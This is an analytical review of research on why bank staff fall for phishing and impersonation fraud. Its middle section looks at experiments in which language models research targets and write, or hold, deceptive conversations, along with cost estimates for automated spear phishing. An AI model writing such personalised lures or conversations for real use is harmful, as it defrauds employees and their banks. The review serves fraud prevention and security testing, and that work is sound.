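Many explanations of why deceptive messages work start with the six principles of influence described by the American psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to obey authority, value what is scarce, copy others (social proof), agree with people they like, return favours and keep their commitments. These habits usually serve employees well. An employee who follows senior managers' instructions without checking each one will almost always be right to do so, and a fraudulent instruction succeeds by looking like a genuine one.

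Gosler explains executive impersonation as a fraudster posing as a senior person and inventing a crisis that only the target can solve. The nondisclosure agreement in the New York case may also have relied on commitment. But almost any successful fraud will fit at least one of six principles after the fact, so an experiment is needed to find out which ones change what employees do.

In October 2017, a multinational financial institution sent a simulated phishing email to 56,365 employees in 20 countries. The email offered restaurant meals at a 95% discount, and each employee received one of five versions at random. One version said that over 100 colleagues had already used the offer, another limited it to the first 200 people, and another came from a "Chief Officer" who called it an organisational priority.

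| Principle used in the email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Social proof | 14.6% |
| Social proof and authority | about 14.3% |
| Social proof and scarcity | about 12.7% |
| Authority | 12.0% |
| Scarcity | 7.8% |

With about 11,000 recipients per version, the gap between 7.8% and 14.6% is too large to be chance, but it may be due to wording, because the institution tested each principle with a single email. The scarcity version told staff to hurry because registration could close within hours, which sounds like ordinary spam. The authority version tested only a weak kind of authority, because the organisers invented the "Chief Officer" to avoid risking the reputations of real managers.

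Studies disagree on whether authority and urgency make phishing emails more effective. Tóth and colleagues found that neither made a measurable difference at their 20 companies. Emails did slightly better if they appealed to helpfulness, seemed to come from inside the company or contained personal details, but even the strongest of these correlations was only 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. They also defined authority so broadly that a Zoom webinar invitation and a DHL delivery notice both counted. In an earlier series of nine simulations with 62,000 public-service employees, authority and urgency did make emails more effective. Tóth and colleagues suggest that staff may have become used to urgent orders since then, but the results may also differ because the definitions do.

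How employees respond to a dinner offer from a fictitious officer is weak evidence of how they would respond to a chief executive they know. Employers seem least willing to test the kind of authority that matters most in payment fraud. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues, for example, cancelled a simulated attack impersonating an executive.

### Attention and habit

Knowing the warning signs of phishing helps only if employees look for them. Psychologists distinguish slow, careful thinking from quick judgements based on a few surface features. People clearing an inbox rely mostly on quick judgements, so they may not recall what they learned in a course. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) describes an eye-tracking study in which participants who could detect phishing looked longer at the header, which shows the sender, but spent less time on emails overall, so they seem to have known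 where to look.

For *A Qualitative Investigation of Bank Employee Experiences of Information Security and Phishing*, Conway, Taib and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 employees of a large financial institution in Australia and New Zealand. Some reported receiving about ten emails a day and others thousands, many of them irrelevant. Workloads varied widely over the year. One employee said that in busy periods they looked only at the subject line and recipients, and ignored any email that did not name them or ask them to act.

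This habit would protect a busy employee from much mass phishing, but not from a message addressed to them personally and marked as needing action. Studies reviewed in *Eyes on the Phish(er)* also suggest that a high workload makes people more likely to respond to phishing emails that seem relevant to them.

*Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on divided attention. Nearly 1,000 people took part, according to *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025). Participants judged emails while remembering other information, which was either two or eight digits according to *Beware Phishing Scams* (LeadingAge Ohio, 2025). Those with more to remember were worse at telling phishing from genuine messages.

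The researchers suggest this happens because people can actively pursue only a few goals at once. An employee answering a client's question is concentrating on the client and doesn't think to check for fraud until something reminds them. A short reminder that some messages might be phishing improved accuracy and partly offset the effect of the memory load. The reminder helped more with emails that promised a reward than with those that threatened a loss.

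Accounts from two of the researchers' universities differ on the threatening emails. Parker reports they made people more vigilant even without a reminder, while Binghamton University quotes a team member as saying they were the hardest to detect. The paper's abstract doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Remembering eight digits reasonably simulates keeping an account number in mind while the telephone rings. But the participants had no customers waiting and had not already seen the same reminder on many emails. A warning banner could easily lose its effect after a few months in a real inbox.

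Interruptions and time pressure also make employees easier to deceive. After people switch tasks, part of their attention stays on the previous one, according to *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing susceptibility. In *Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019), participants made more errors of judgement when asked to respond faster. An urgent request therefore helps a fraudster by giving the employee both a reason to act and less time to think.

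### When a message fits the job

Two emails from the experiment by Tóth and colleagues show that listing an email's persuasive techniques explains little about why it works. "HR Personal Information Update" and "Can you assist me with this?" both seemed to come from inside the company, used personal details and appealed to curiosity and helpfulness. The first deceived 10.8% of its recipients and the second 0.8%. The researchers also classed the first as authoritative, but authority made no difference across the study. A more likely reason for the gap is that employees sometimes have to update their details with human resources, whereas a vague request for help matches no particular task.

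The Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes this fit into account when rating how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. The person running a simulation first counts the visible cues that something is wrong, such as spelling mistakes, a mismatched address or a generic greeting. Fewer cues make an email harder to detect. The scale classes up to eight cues as few, nine to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many.

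The rater then scores what NIST calls premise alignment, meaning how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. Five aspects each receive 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points:

Premise alignment = workplace process + relevance to the job + match with other events + worry about not clicking − earlier training or warnings

A total of 18 or more means high alignment, 11 to 17 medium, and 10 or less low. An email with few cues and high alignment is very difficult to detect, while one with many cues and low alignment is among the easiest.

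For example, a rater might score an emailed change to a supplier's bank details as follows. The points are invented.

| Aspect | Accounts payable | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a workplace process | 8 | 2 |
| Relevant to the job | 8 | 0 |
| Matches other events | 2 | 2 |
| Worry about not clicking | 6 | 0 |
| Earlier training or warnings | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 20 (high) | 0 (low) |

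If the email has six visible cues, it is very difficult for accounts payable to detect but only moderately difficult for the developers. The danger depends on the combination of message and job, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. At the fintech firm that Rozema and Davis studied, emails rated harder to detect on this scale also drew more clicks.

The scores depend on the rater's judgement and on how well the rater knows each department's work. A bank-wide average would hide the difference between the two teams. The email is most dangerous for the team that can send money.

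### Differences between people

In the dinner experiment, employees in their first year were more likely to click than everyone else, whichever version of the email they received. Managers clicked less than other staff overall, though the difference was not significant for the email that used social proof alone or the one that combined it with authority. Men and women clicked equally often. Employees aged 41 and over were more likely than younger ones to fall for the social proof email.

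Employees gain experience, so the same person may be harder to deceive a year later. Possible reasons for the lower rate among managers include less interest in a cheap dinner. It would be unwise to conclude that senior people are safer with payments, since the Fideuram fraud began with the chairman.

The evidence on personality and thinking style is more limited. Jones and colleagues found that cognitive differences partly explained who fell for fraudulent emails, but these differences are a poor basis for deciding who may work in a treasury department.

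Chance explained most of the repeated clicking in the experiment by Lain and colleagues, and Tóth and colleagues found a similar pattern. About 12.5% of their participants fell for more than one email, compared with about 9% expected by chance alone. Staff who joined or left during the year account for some of the difference.

### Why some employees click repeatedly

The most detailed study of repeat clicking is *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* by Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026). It covers 19,341 employees of a large research university, who received simulated phishing emails in 17 campaigns between June 2016 and February 2020. The average employee took part in about ten. A training page appeared immediately when someone clicked.

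Employees who had clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Clicking may make people more likely to click again, for instance by teaching them that nothing bad happens, or those who clicked may have been more likely to all along.

Comparing the two groups directly can't separate these explanations, because an employee's past behaviour affects both the latest click and the next one. Hydari and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each employee was to click, given their earlier clicks and reports and the time since the previous email. They gave more weight to employees whose response was unexpected given their history. After weighting, the employees who clicked and those who did not had similar histories, so the researchers could compare their next responses more fairly.

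The researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between people. The records did not show how trusting or busy someone was, so the researchers relied on indirect signs, including the person's type of job and whether they had clicked on their first email.

| Adjusted for | Estimated increase in the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 percentage points |
| Past behaviour | 9.8 points |
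| Lasting differences between people | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

Making both adjustments gives a larger effect than adjusting only for lasting differences, possibly because the combined model captures those differences less completely. The researchers therefore treat 7.1 points as the upper limit of the effect and 1.4 as the lower limit.

The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking reflects "who employees are", and put the share at roughly 85% to 90%. That figure uses the lower limit for the effect of an earlier click. At the upper limit, which is also their main estimate, the earlier click accounts for 7.1 of the 11.6 points, or 61%, leaving 39% for lasting differences between employees. Their conclusion is correct if the true effect is below about 5.8 points, half the total. Most of the range is below that, but the study doesn't rule out a larger effect.

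Hydari and colleagues count the job environment, such as a high-pressure role, among the lasting differences between employees. A payroll clerk who has to open attachments from strangers could therefore look just as prone to clicking as an unusually trusting professor. The researchers adjusted for broad departments and job types, but a third of the employees had no recorded role, and two people in the same department can receive very different email.

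A click also had a larger effect when the next email was similar. The researchers recorded whether each email used authority, urgency, money, curiosity or an internal context. They measured similarity by dividing the number of features two emails shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, if one used authority and urgency and the next used authority and curiosity, they shared one feature out of three, a similarity of 0.33. An earlier click raised the chance of another by 4.1 percentage points when the next email shared no features, and by 11.1 points when it had the same features. This suggests that many people are vulnerable to particular kinds of message rather than to phishing in general.

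Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of clicking from the effect of the page. The effect was slightly larger for employees who stayed on the page for at least 20 seconds (8.0 points) than for those who left within 10 (6.9). Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page without consequences made clicking seem safe. But the employees who read it may have been more inclined to read whatever appeared on their screens.

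Some pages used emotion or explained the mental shortcuts behind the mistake. With these pages, the estimated effect fell from 6.2 points to 1.3, and it fell close to zero when people were also encouraged to report suspicious emails. But the university used this approach only with emails that appealed to curiosity, and repeat clicking was less common after those emails anyway. A bank could test the pages properly by showing them at random.

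### Workload and sanctions inside banks

Bauer, Bernroider and Chudzikowski interviewed 23 employees and ten security managers at three banks in Central and Eastern Europe for *Prevention is better than cure!* (2017). Branch employees described a heavy workload and customers who expected quick answers. One said staff stood "with practically one leg in prison" because customers could not understand why some things were impossible. Employees excused rule-breaking by saying they were helping the customer or had no choice.

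Criminologists call such excuses neutralisation, because they let people break a rule without seeing themselves as dishonest or careless. A fraudster who poses as an important client in a hurry gives staff such an excuse. Staff at the banks' headquarters, by contrast, thought mainly of outside hackers and did not consider their own behaviour very relevant to security.

The three banks ran very different programmes. One held a month-long campaign with quizzes and a fictional employee who broke the rules and made common excuses for it. In the interviews, its staff made fewer of these excuses than staff at the other two banks. This is encouraging, but other differences between the banks could explain the result. The researchers also found participants through the banks' risk managers, which may have biased the sample.

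Another of the banks kept a blacklist of employees who had broken security rules, and managers contacted them to explain their mistakes. It also made staff sign an agreement on how they would handle information. Long-serving employees took this as a sign of mistrust and thought the bank wanted to be able to claim compensation from them after an incident. Even the bank's security managers doubted the signatures were useful.

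Conway and colleagues review conflicting research on sanctions. Criminologists generally expect people to follow rules more often when punishment is certain and severe, but some studies of security behaviour find only a weak effect, particularly where staff can explain away what they did. The university that Hydari and colleagues studied did not penalise clicking, though its security team wanted tougher treatment of repeat clickers. The researchers would like to see the same analysis at an employer that punishes people. Such a study should also count unreported mistakes.

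Most of the employees Conway and colleagues interviewed felt safe at work because they trusted the bank's technology and processes. One answered "Not in the slightest" when asked whether they felt vulnerable. The employees felt much more exposed at home. Visible security may therefore make people less careful, though interviews with 18 volunteers aren't enough to establish how common this is.

In the interviews, employees who considered themselves good with computers also said they had told colleagues about being deceived, so that others could avoid the same trick. Less confident employees kept quiet or expected to, and one worried that people would think "how dumb she is". If this pattern is general, the employees who need the most help will be the least likely to tell a security team that they were deceived.

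### Rank, secrecy and national culture

The best evidence on deference and secrecy still comes from the frauds themselves, as interviews about workload don't explain why an employee obeys someone posing as the chief executive. In the New York case, for example, the "Lawyer Call" script used both deference and secrecy. Employees who are unsure what to do often look at how their colleagues behave, but they can't do this when they have to keep a request secret.

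Phishing simulations are badly suited to studying this, because recipients can usually ask the person at the next desk. Tóth and colleagues used random groups partly to stop staff from warning one another. This makes the measurements cleaner, but it also limits the kind of conversation that might have saved Fideuram.

Claims about national culture have even less behavioural evidence behind them. They often use power distance, which measures how far people accept that power is unequally shared. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared IBM employees' questionnaire answers across countries, popularised the measure. If power distance affects compliance, employees in countries where it is high should be less willing to question a senior manager's payment request. This is plausible, but a national average is a weak guide to an individual employee, and a bank with an open culture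 may differ greatly from the country around it.

The dinner experiment could have provided a first test, since it covered countries as different as Australia, Japan and Vietnam. But the published results compare staff by sex, age, length of service and managerial status, not by country. Even a comparison by country would not show who refused an order, because the experiment measured clicks on a discount offer.

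Research on culture and compliance often relies on questionnaires about what people intend to do. *The Effects of Awareness Programs on Information Security in Banks* analyses 183 responses from German bank employees and finds that awareness programmes and monitoring both matter for compliance. The responses are self-reported, and many people who sincerely intend to follow the rules have never had a chief executive phone and order them to break those rules. Conway and colleagues note that general attitude questions have long been known to predict specific behaviour poorly.

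### What each view gains

Supporters of training can cite the fact that newcomers have something to learn, and experiments in which a brief reminder improved people's judgement. Evidence of lasting differences between people supports training less than it seems to. If some employees remain easy to deceive after ten campaigns, a bank might do better to limit what they can pay or approve than to send them on another course.

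Research on attention gives the strongest support to critics of the view that employees are the weakest link in security. Memory load and time pressure worsen people's judgement, and both depend heavily on how an employer organises work. The research lacks a field experiment in which a bank reduces this pressure and measures whether fewer people fall for a fraud. Research on how closely messages fit the recipient's job supports the case for independent checks, because even careful people have little reason to suspect a message that closely matches their work.

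These influences probably also work in combination. In *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility*, Hable (2024) looks for combinations of conditions in the attack, the organisation and the situation, instead of estimating the effect of each one separately. A new employee might handle an urgent request safely on a quiet day but pay a fraudulent invoice on a busy day, when an experienced colleague might still catch it.

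A bank could separate the effects of the person and the workplace by following employees who change jobs within the bank. If their failure rate stays the same after they move from a busy payments desk to a quieter department, the cause is probably personal. If it moves towards their new colleagues' rate, the job matters more. People who change jobs are not a random sample, so the bank should compare moves in both directions.

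The bank could also compare the same payments staff under different pressure by sending them similar simulated requests on randomly chosen dates in busy and quiet weeks. Detecting an increase in skipped callbacks from 10% to 13% would take roughly 1,800 requests in each condition. With 200 payments staff, each person would receive nine requests in busy weeks and nine in quiet ones, which would take a year and a half at one a month. The bank should record whether each employee makes the callback, since clicking on a link is a poor guide to how someone handles an order to pay.

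## Whether AI-written messages deceive more people

Busy payments staff judge many requests by how they look, so better-written requests might deceive more staff. Warnings about AI-written phishing often combine three separate claims: that it deceives a larger share of recipients, that AI makes researching individuals cheap enough for criminals to do it for everyone, and that AI removes the spelling and style mistakes staff learned to look for. Criminals could profit from cheaper research even if AI-written messages worked no better than human-written ones.

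### The trial behind the 54% figure

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers built an AI system that looked each person up online and wrote them an email based on what it found. The fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as an email written by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI emails that a person could correct, and 12% for an ordinary spam message edited until it passed email filters.

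Each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more. It shows that a relevant email deceives more people than spam, but the AI's true success rate could be 20 points above or below the experts'. The experts wrote a single email about interdisciplinary research for their whole group. That worked because the participants were students and researchers, but it would be harder to write one email that suited a bank's cashiers, traders and accountants.

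Microsoft later publicised a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing, and SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats Microsoft's warning that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Both figures, and the 12% Microsoft used for comparison, match those of Heiding and colleagues, so they almost certainly come from this small trial rather than from attacks on Microsoft's customers. The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* says the comparison is with "human ones", but human experts did as well as the AI in the trial.

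In an earlier trial with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written with a human method drew more clicks than those written by GPT-4. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* gives the click rates as 74% and 37%. Within a year the AI rate had risen by 17 points and the human rate had fallen by 20, so the fall in the human rate accounted for more than half of the narrowing of the gap.

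### Experiments on employees

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested 9,129 employees of a large public university. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote phishing emails from the same instructions. The researchers then edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency, so that the emails differed mainly in wording. The emails bypassed the email filters and seemed to come from inside the university.

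| Story in the email | Clicks, human-written | Clicks, AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor asks about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Reserve glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Offer of remote work | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All emails | 10.9% | 12.2% |

The overall difference is small enough to be chance. The AI's advantage with the eclipse email is too large for that, but it rests on only one text by each author. The story mattered much more than the author, since the supervisor's request drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer. The 202 finance employees clicked about as often as everyone else (12.9% against 11.5%), although they opened fewer of the emails.

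Unlike this experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of researching recipients. It involved 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The study's language-model system found public information linked to the email addresses of about half the staff and used it to write individual emails to 3,310 people, typically a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 people, using the same sender identities and spending seven minutes on each email. The remaining employees received a generic email.

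| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic, human-written (password reset) | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written (staff survey) | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, while the text of their institute's announcement, BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures probably overstate the effect, because most recipients of generic emails had no public information online, and such people clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had public information, and just under 6% of them clicked on average. Recipients of personalised emails clicked about 1.7 times as often as that group. Some of the remaining difference may be due to the stories used in the emails, since an academic might find a conference more interesting than a password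 reset.

The comparison between the AI and the human researcher is fairer, because both had the same information and similar topics. The human did clearly better. However, the AI models were small and ran on the researchers' own hardware, and a brief trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how today's strongest models would compare with a skilled person.

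About 6% of the people with the most public information clicked on the AI's personalised emails, compared with more than 12% of everyone else. When the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept less closely to the details that made an email feel personal. An executive's long public record may therefore help an automated attacker less than expected, at least until the models get better at choosing what to use.

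*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) studied phishing against organisations of different sizes. According to Czybik and colleagues, the study had 36,699 participants, and its AI-written emails achieved click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Those emails were not personalised, and only some of them did better than traditional phishing.

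### Spelling and style

AI removes many of the old warning signs of phishing. Earlier analyses that *SoK* reviews found fewer obvious spelling and grammar errors in AI-written phishing. People also seem unable to recognise AI writing by its style. In a pilot study described in Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages*, 25 volunteers tried to distinguish personalised text messages written by GPT-4 from ones written by students. They were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

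In Bethany and colleagues' university study, some employees who entered their details on the fake page said they had first checked for typos. Finding none may have reassured them, but the questionnaire's respondents said the internal address had influenced them most. Only 34 of the 463 people who entered data responded.

The people who wrote the messages in these experiments already wrote well, so the results can't show how many more people a criminal with poor English could deceive by using AI to correct mistakes. The increase may be large. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed people from Southeast Asian compounds that run romance and investment scams. All 34 people interviewed since late 2024 said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies.

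### Who becomes worth attacking

Phishing used to pay badly for most of those who tried it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, cite a 2016 simulation which suggested that only people with a strong taste for risk would bother. Their own model compares what a message earns with what it costs:

Expected profit = (chance of a click × chance that a click brings in money × amount) − (time × hourly wage) − other costs

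One estimate of phishing profits uses a conversion rate from legitimate marketing, with 2.35% of clicks bringing in money, and values each success at $136. With a 54.2% click rate, an expert's email earns an average of about $1.73 (0.542 × 0.0235 × $136). It takes half an hour to write, which costs $2.74 at the average Russian wage, so the criminal loses about a dollar. An AI email earns almost the same but costs about 14 cents, leaving a profit of $1.58. After spending an estimated $16,120 to develop the system, the criminal would break even at about 10,000 targets.

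These amounts suit mass fraud on consumers better than payment fraud on a bank, and the model leaves out the work needed to get money from a target who has clicked. A bank employee who answers a fraudulent email will usually have questions that someone has to answer. In an example with invented figures, one target in 1,000 eventually sends money, whether a person or an AI writes the messages. One target in 20 answers the first email, and each of those conversations costs $50 in time if a criminal writes the replies or $1 in computing if an AI does.

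| Method | Research and first email | Replies, averaged over all targets | Total per target | Smallest payment worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | $40.00 | $2.50 | $42.50 | $42,500 |
| AI researches and writes the first email | $0.10 | $2.50 | $2.60 | $2,600 |
| AI also handles the replies | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.15 | $150 |

The last column is the total cost divided by the chance of success. A treasurer who can send $1 million was worth attacking even by hand, because the expected gain is $1,000. For an accounts clerk at a small credit union who can send $10,000, the expected gain is $10, so an attack by hand loses $32.50 on average, while one using AI research makes $7.40. If the AI's emails succeeded half as often, the smallest worthwhile payment would be $5,200, so the clerk would still be worth attacking.

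The Braunschweig results show the same trade-off with real click rates. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The human researcher spent seven minutes on each email, which would cost about $4 at the average US wage. The researcher's emails were more than twice as likely to get a click, but would still cost $17 per click.

Real criminals may not save that much, because some pay their workers very little. People from the scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than using AI to automate the conversations. Falling AI prices or police raids on the compounds could change that.

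### When AI holds the conversation

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could keep up a deception for a week. They asked 22 volunteers, who were members of the public rather than bank staff, to chat by text every day with two new acquaintances. The volunteers didn't know that one was an AI system. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

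That is roughly ten people against four, and the AI recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training and lacked a professional fraudster's experience. Even so, volunteers trusted the AI more, with one calling it "a very good listener", and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

An employee who receives a payment request in the chief executive's name has less time to form a bond with the sender and more reason to question the request. The scam compounds seem to recognise this difference, since they leave the final stage, when the victim pays, to their most experienced people because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

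Research on longer exchanges often involves no human participants. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 conversations in which one AI model plays the scammer and another the victim. This is a safe way to study tactics, but it doesn't reproduce the pressures on a real accounts clerk, such as fear of a boss or other work to finish.

### How much real phishing AI writes

The best-known estimate of AI use in phishing comes from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quotes the agency as saying that "reportedly over 80%" of phishing emails from September 2024 to February 2025 used AI "to some extent". In an awareness notice, ENISA applies the figure to all social engineering, which would include telephone calls. A survey of security research, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025),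 gives 82.6% for almost the same months, so both figures may well come from the same count.

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reports very different figures. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds*, AI-generated phishing made up less than 5% of the attacks Hoxhunt saw for most of 2025, then jumped to 56% in December. ENISA and Hoxhunt probably define AI use differently or see different emails, because otherwise the share would have to have fallen sharply in early 2025 and recovered at the end of the year. "To some extent" could include a criminal who only had a message translated.

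Nobody can check these percentages properly, because a well-edited human email and an AI-written one can be identical. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI misses cases where the victim didn't notice it. Even a correct percentage would measure only how often criminals write with AI, not whether doing so deceives more people.

Total phishing volume shows no surge. Microsoft counted 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise*, and 7.6 billion in the second, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*. But totals are a poor guide to spear phishing, which makes up 0.1% of phishing emails according to a security company's estimate cited by Czybik and colleagues. At that share, even a tenfold increase in spear phishing would add less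 than 1% to the total.

Attackers also seem to be moving away from email. CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, reports in its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* that spear phishing by email fell from 41% to 31% of attempts to gain access, while voice phishing and several other methods grew. Microsoft (2025) describes ransomware groups switching from phishing emails to telephone calls and fake technical support. This shift would be surprising if AI had made email far more effective, unless telephone calls have improved even more.

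### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that old techniques of persuasion still account for most successful deception. In the university experiment, a request from a supervisor worked equally well whether a person or an AI wrote it. The false lawyer in the New York indictment used a handwritten script. Companies that sell defences also have an interest in making AI sound decisive.

Hoxhunt claims that AI now writes better phishing emails than its human experts. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) reports that the AI emails succeeded 2.9% of the time in March 2023 and 2.78% in March 2025, so they had not improved. They came out ahead because the success rate of the human-written emails fell from 4.2% to 2.25%.

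*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also suggests that AI-written phishing emails owe their advantage mainly to personal detail and less to fluent writing. The study used AI judges to compare AI-written emails, based on people's social media posts, with thousands of reported phishing emails. The judges found personalisation in 75% to 92% of the AI emails but in only 8.6% of the real spear phishing. The study didn't measure clicks, and some of the real emails may have been AI-written too.

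The sceptics seem to be right about wording, since AI-written generic emails did no better than human ones at Braunschweig and barely better in the study by Bethany and colleagues. Their argument is weaker for emails tailored to the target. Personal details made emails more persuasive long before AI, but collecting them took time, and a criminal can now use AI to do this for thousands of people at a few cents each. Most of the experiments also compare AI with skilled writers, whom few criminals can employ.

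### A test on bank staff

A bank could settle much of this by randomly dividing its employees into four groups and sending each group either generic or personalised emails, written by either AI or people. All four groups should get the same basic story from the same supposed sender, which neither university study fully achieved. To detect a rise in clicks from 10% to 12%, the bank would need about 3,800 people in each group it compares. Writing that many personalised emails by hand would take about 440 hours at seven minutes each. But if the human advantage is as large as at Braunschweig, about 110 people per group would be enough.

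The emails should also go through the bank's ordinary filters, and a blocked email should count as a failed attack. Both university studies let their emails bypass the filters. When Czybik and colleagues did run their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949. Heiding and colleagues asked an AI model to look for suspicious emails. It caught 97% of 363 phishing messages without a false alarm, but they tested it on only 18 genuine emails, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. A bank would struggle to use a filter that wrongly stopped even 2% of its genuine email.

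The bank should also record who replies, who enters a payment and who makes the required callback, because clicks are the wrong final measure for payment fraud. It should let the AI or a trained person answer employees' questions during the exercise. It should analyse payments staff separately and probably pool their results with those from other banks, because even a large bank may have only a few hundred such staff. The bank would need to repeat the test as models improve, since GPT-4 and the small models used at Braunschweig are already well behind those that criminals can use.

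## Whether people can recognise cloned voices and faked video

Criminals have been moving from email to the telephone, where employees can judge the caller's voice as well as the words. Most people believe they would know a colleague's voice. If they are right, a bank could rely partly on its staff to recognise callers; otherwise, a familiar voice is no better proof of identity than a name at the bottom of an email.

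### How researchers measure recognition

Participants in listening experiments judge either whether a single recording is human or synthetic, or whether the same person is speaking in two recordings. An employee on the telephone mostly faces the second task, because they want to know whether the caller is the chief executive and may never wonder whether the voice comes from a computer.

The hit rate is the share of fakes that a listener calls fake. The false alarm rate is the share of real recordings that the listener wrongly calls fake. When half the recordings are fake, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, which is the chance level. Someone who calls every recording fake also scores 50%, with a perfect hit rate, so a hit rate means little without the false alarm rate. Many researchers combine the two in a measure called d′ (d-prime):

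d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% give a score of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A listener who cannot tell real voices from fake ones scores zero, however suspicious or trusting they are.

When fake calls are rare, most of the alarms that human listeners raise are false, as with detection software. Suppose one call in 10,000 is fake and an employee judges 80% of both real and fake calls correctly. Over 10,000 calls, the employee would wrongly suspect about 2,000 genuine callers and have an 80% chance of catching the fake, which is about 2,500 false alarms for each fake caught. Even at 99% accuracy, there would be about 100 false alarms for each fake caught. The employee could lower this ratio by judging only calls that ask for money. If one in 100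 of those were fake, 80% accuracy would give about 25 false alarms for each fake caught.

### Synthetic and cloned voices

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted 73% of the fakes. The test used only one speaker in each language and sentences lasting 2 to 11 seconds.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), whose preprint was titled *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers on fakes of all kinds. According to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), overall accuracy was 55.5%, and audio was the easiest kind to detect, at 62%.

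Averages like these hide large differences between tests. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 papers on voice deepfakes. Many reported accuracies between 60% and 80%, but a few were well below 50%. The lowest figure, 16%, came from recordings that mixed real and synthetic speech. Listeners in that test chose between three answers, so guessing would also have scored less than 50%.

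Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) report the most useful experiment for payment fraud in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each. They then asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person, without mentioning that some voices were synthetic. The typical listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real and from one person, and 11% of the time when they came from two people with similar voices. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time.

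Another 300 listeners judged single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, so they mistook about a third of the real voices for clones. In the office with one fake call in 10,000, these rates would produce more than 5,000 false alarms for each fake caught.

Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. Their experiment doesn't quite test that advice, because the "unscripted" clones repeated a real person's spontaneous answer and listeners couldn't ask questions. Open-ended questions may expose an impostor mainly because they don't know the answer, rather than because the voice sounds wrong.

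Müller and Choong ran the largest of these tests, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements of recordings from 138 speech systems. Müller also works for a company that sells synthetic voices. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, and 64.1% of the real recordings, compared with 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. That may be right, but the newer game also drew real recordings from newer collections, and some of those may have sounded worse.

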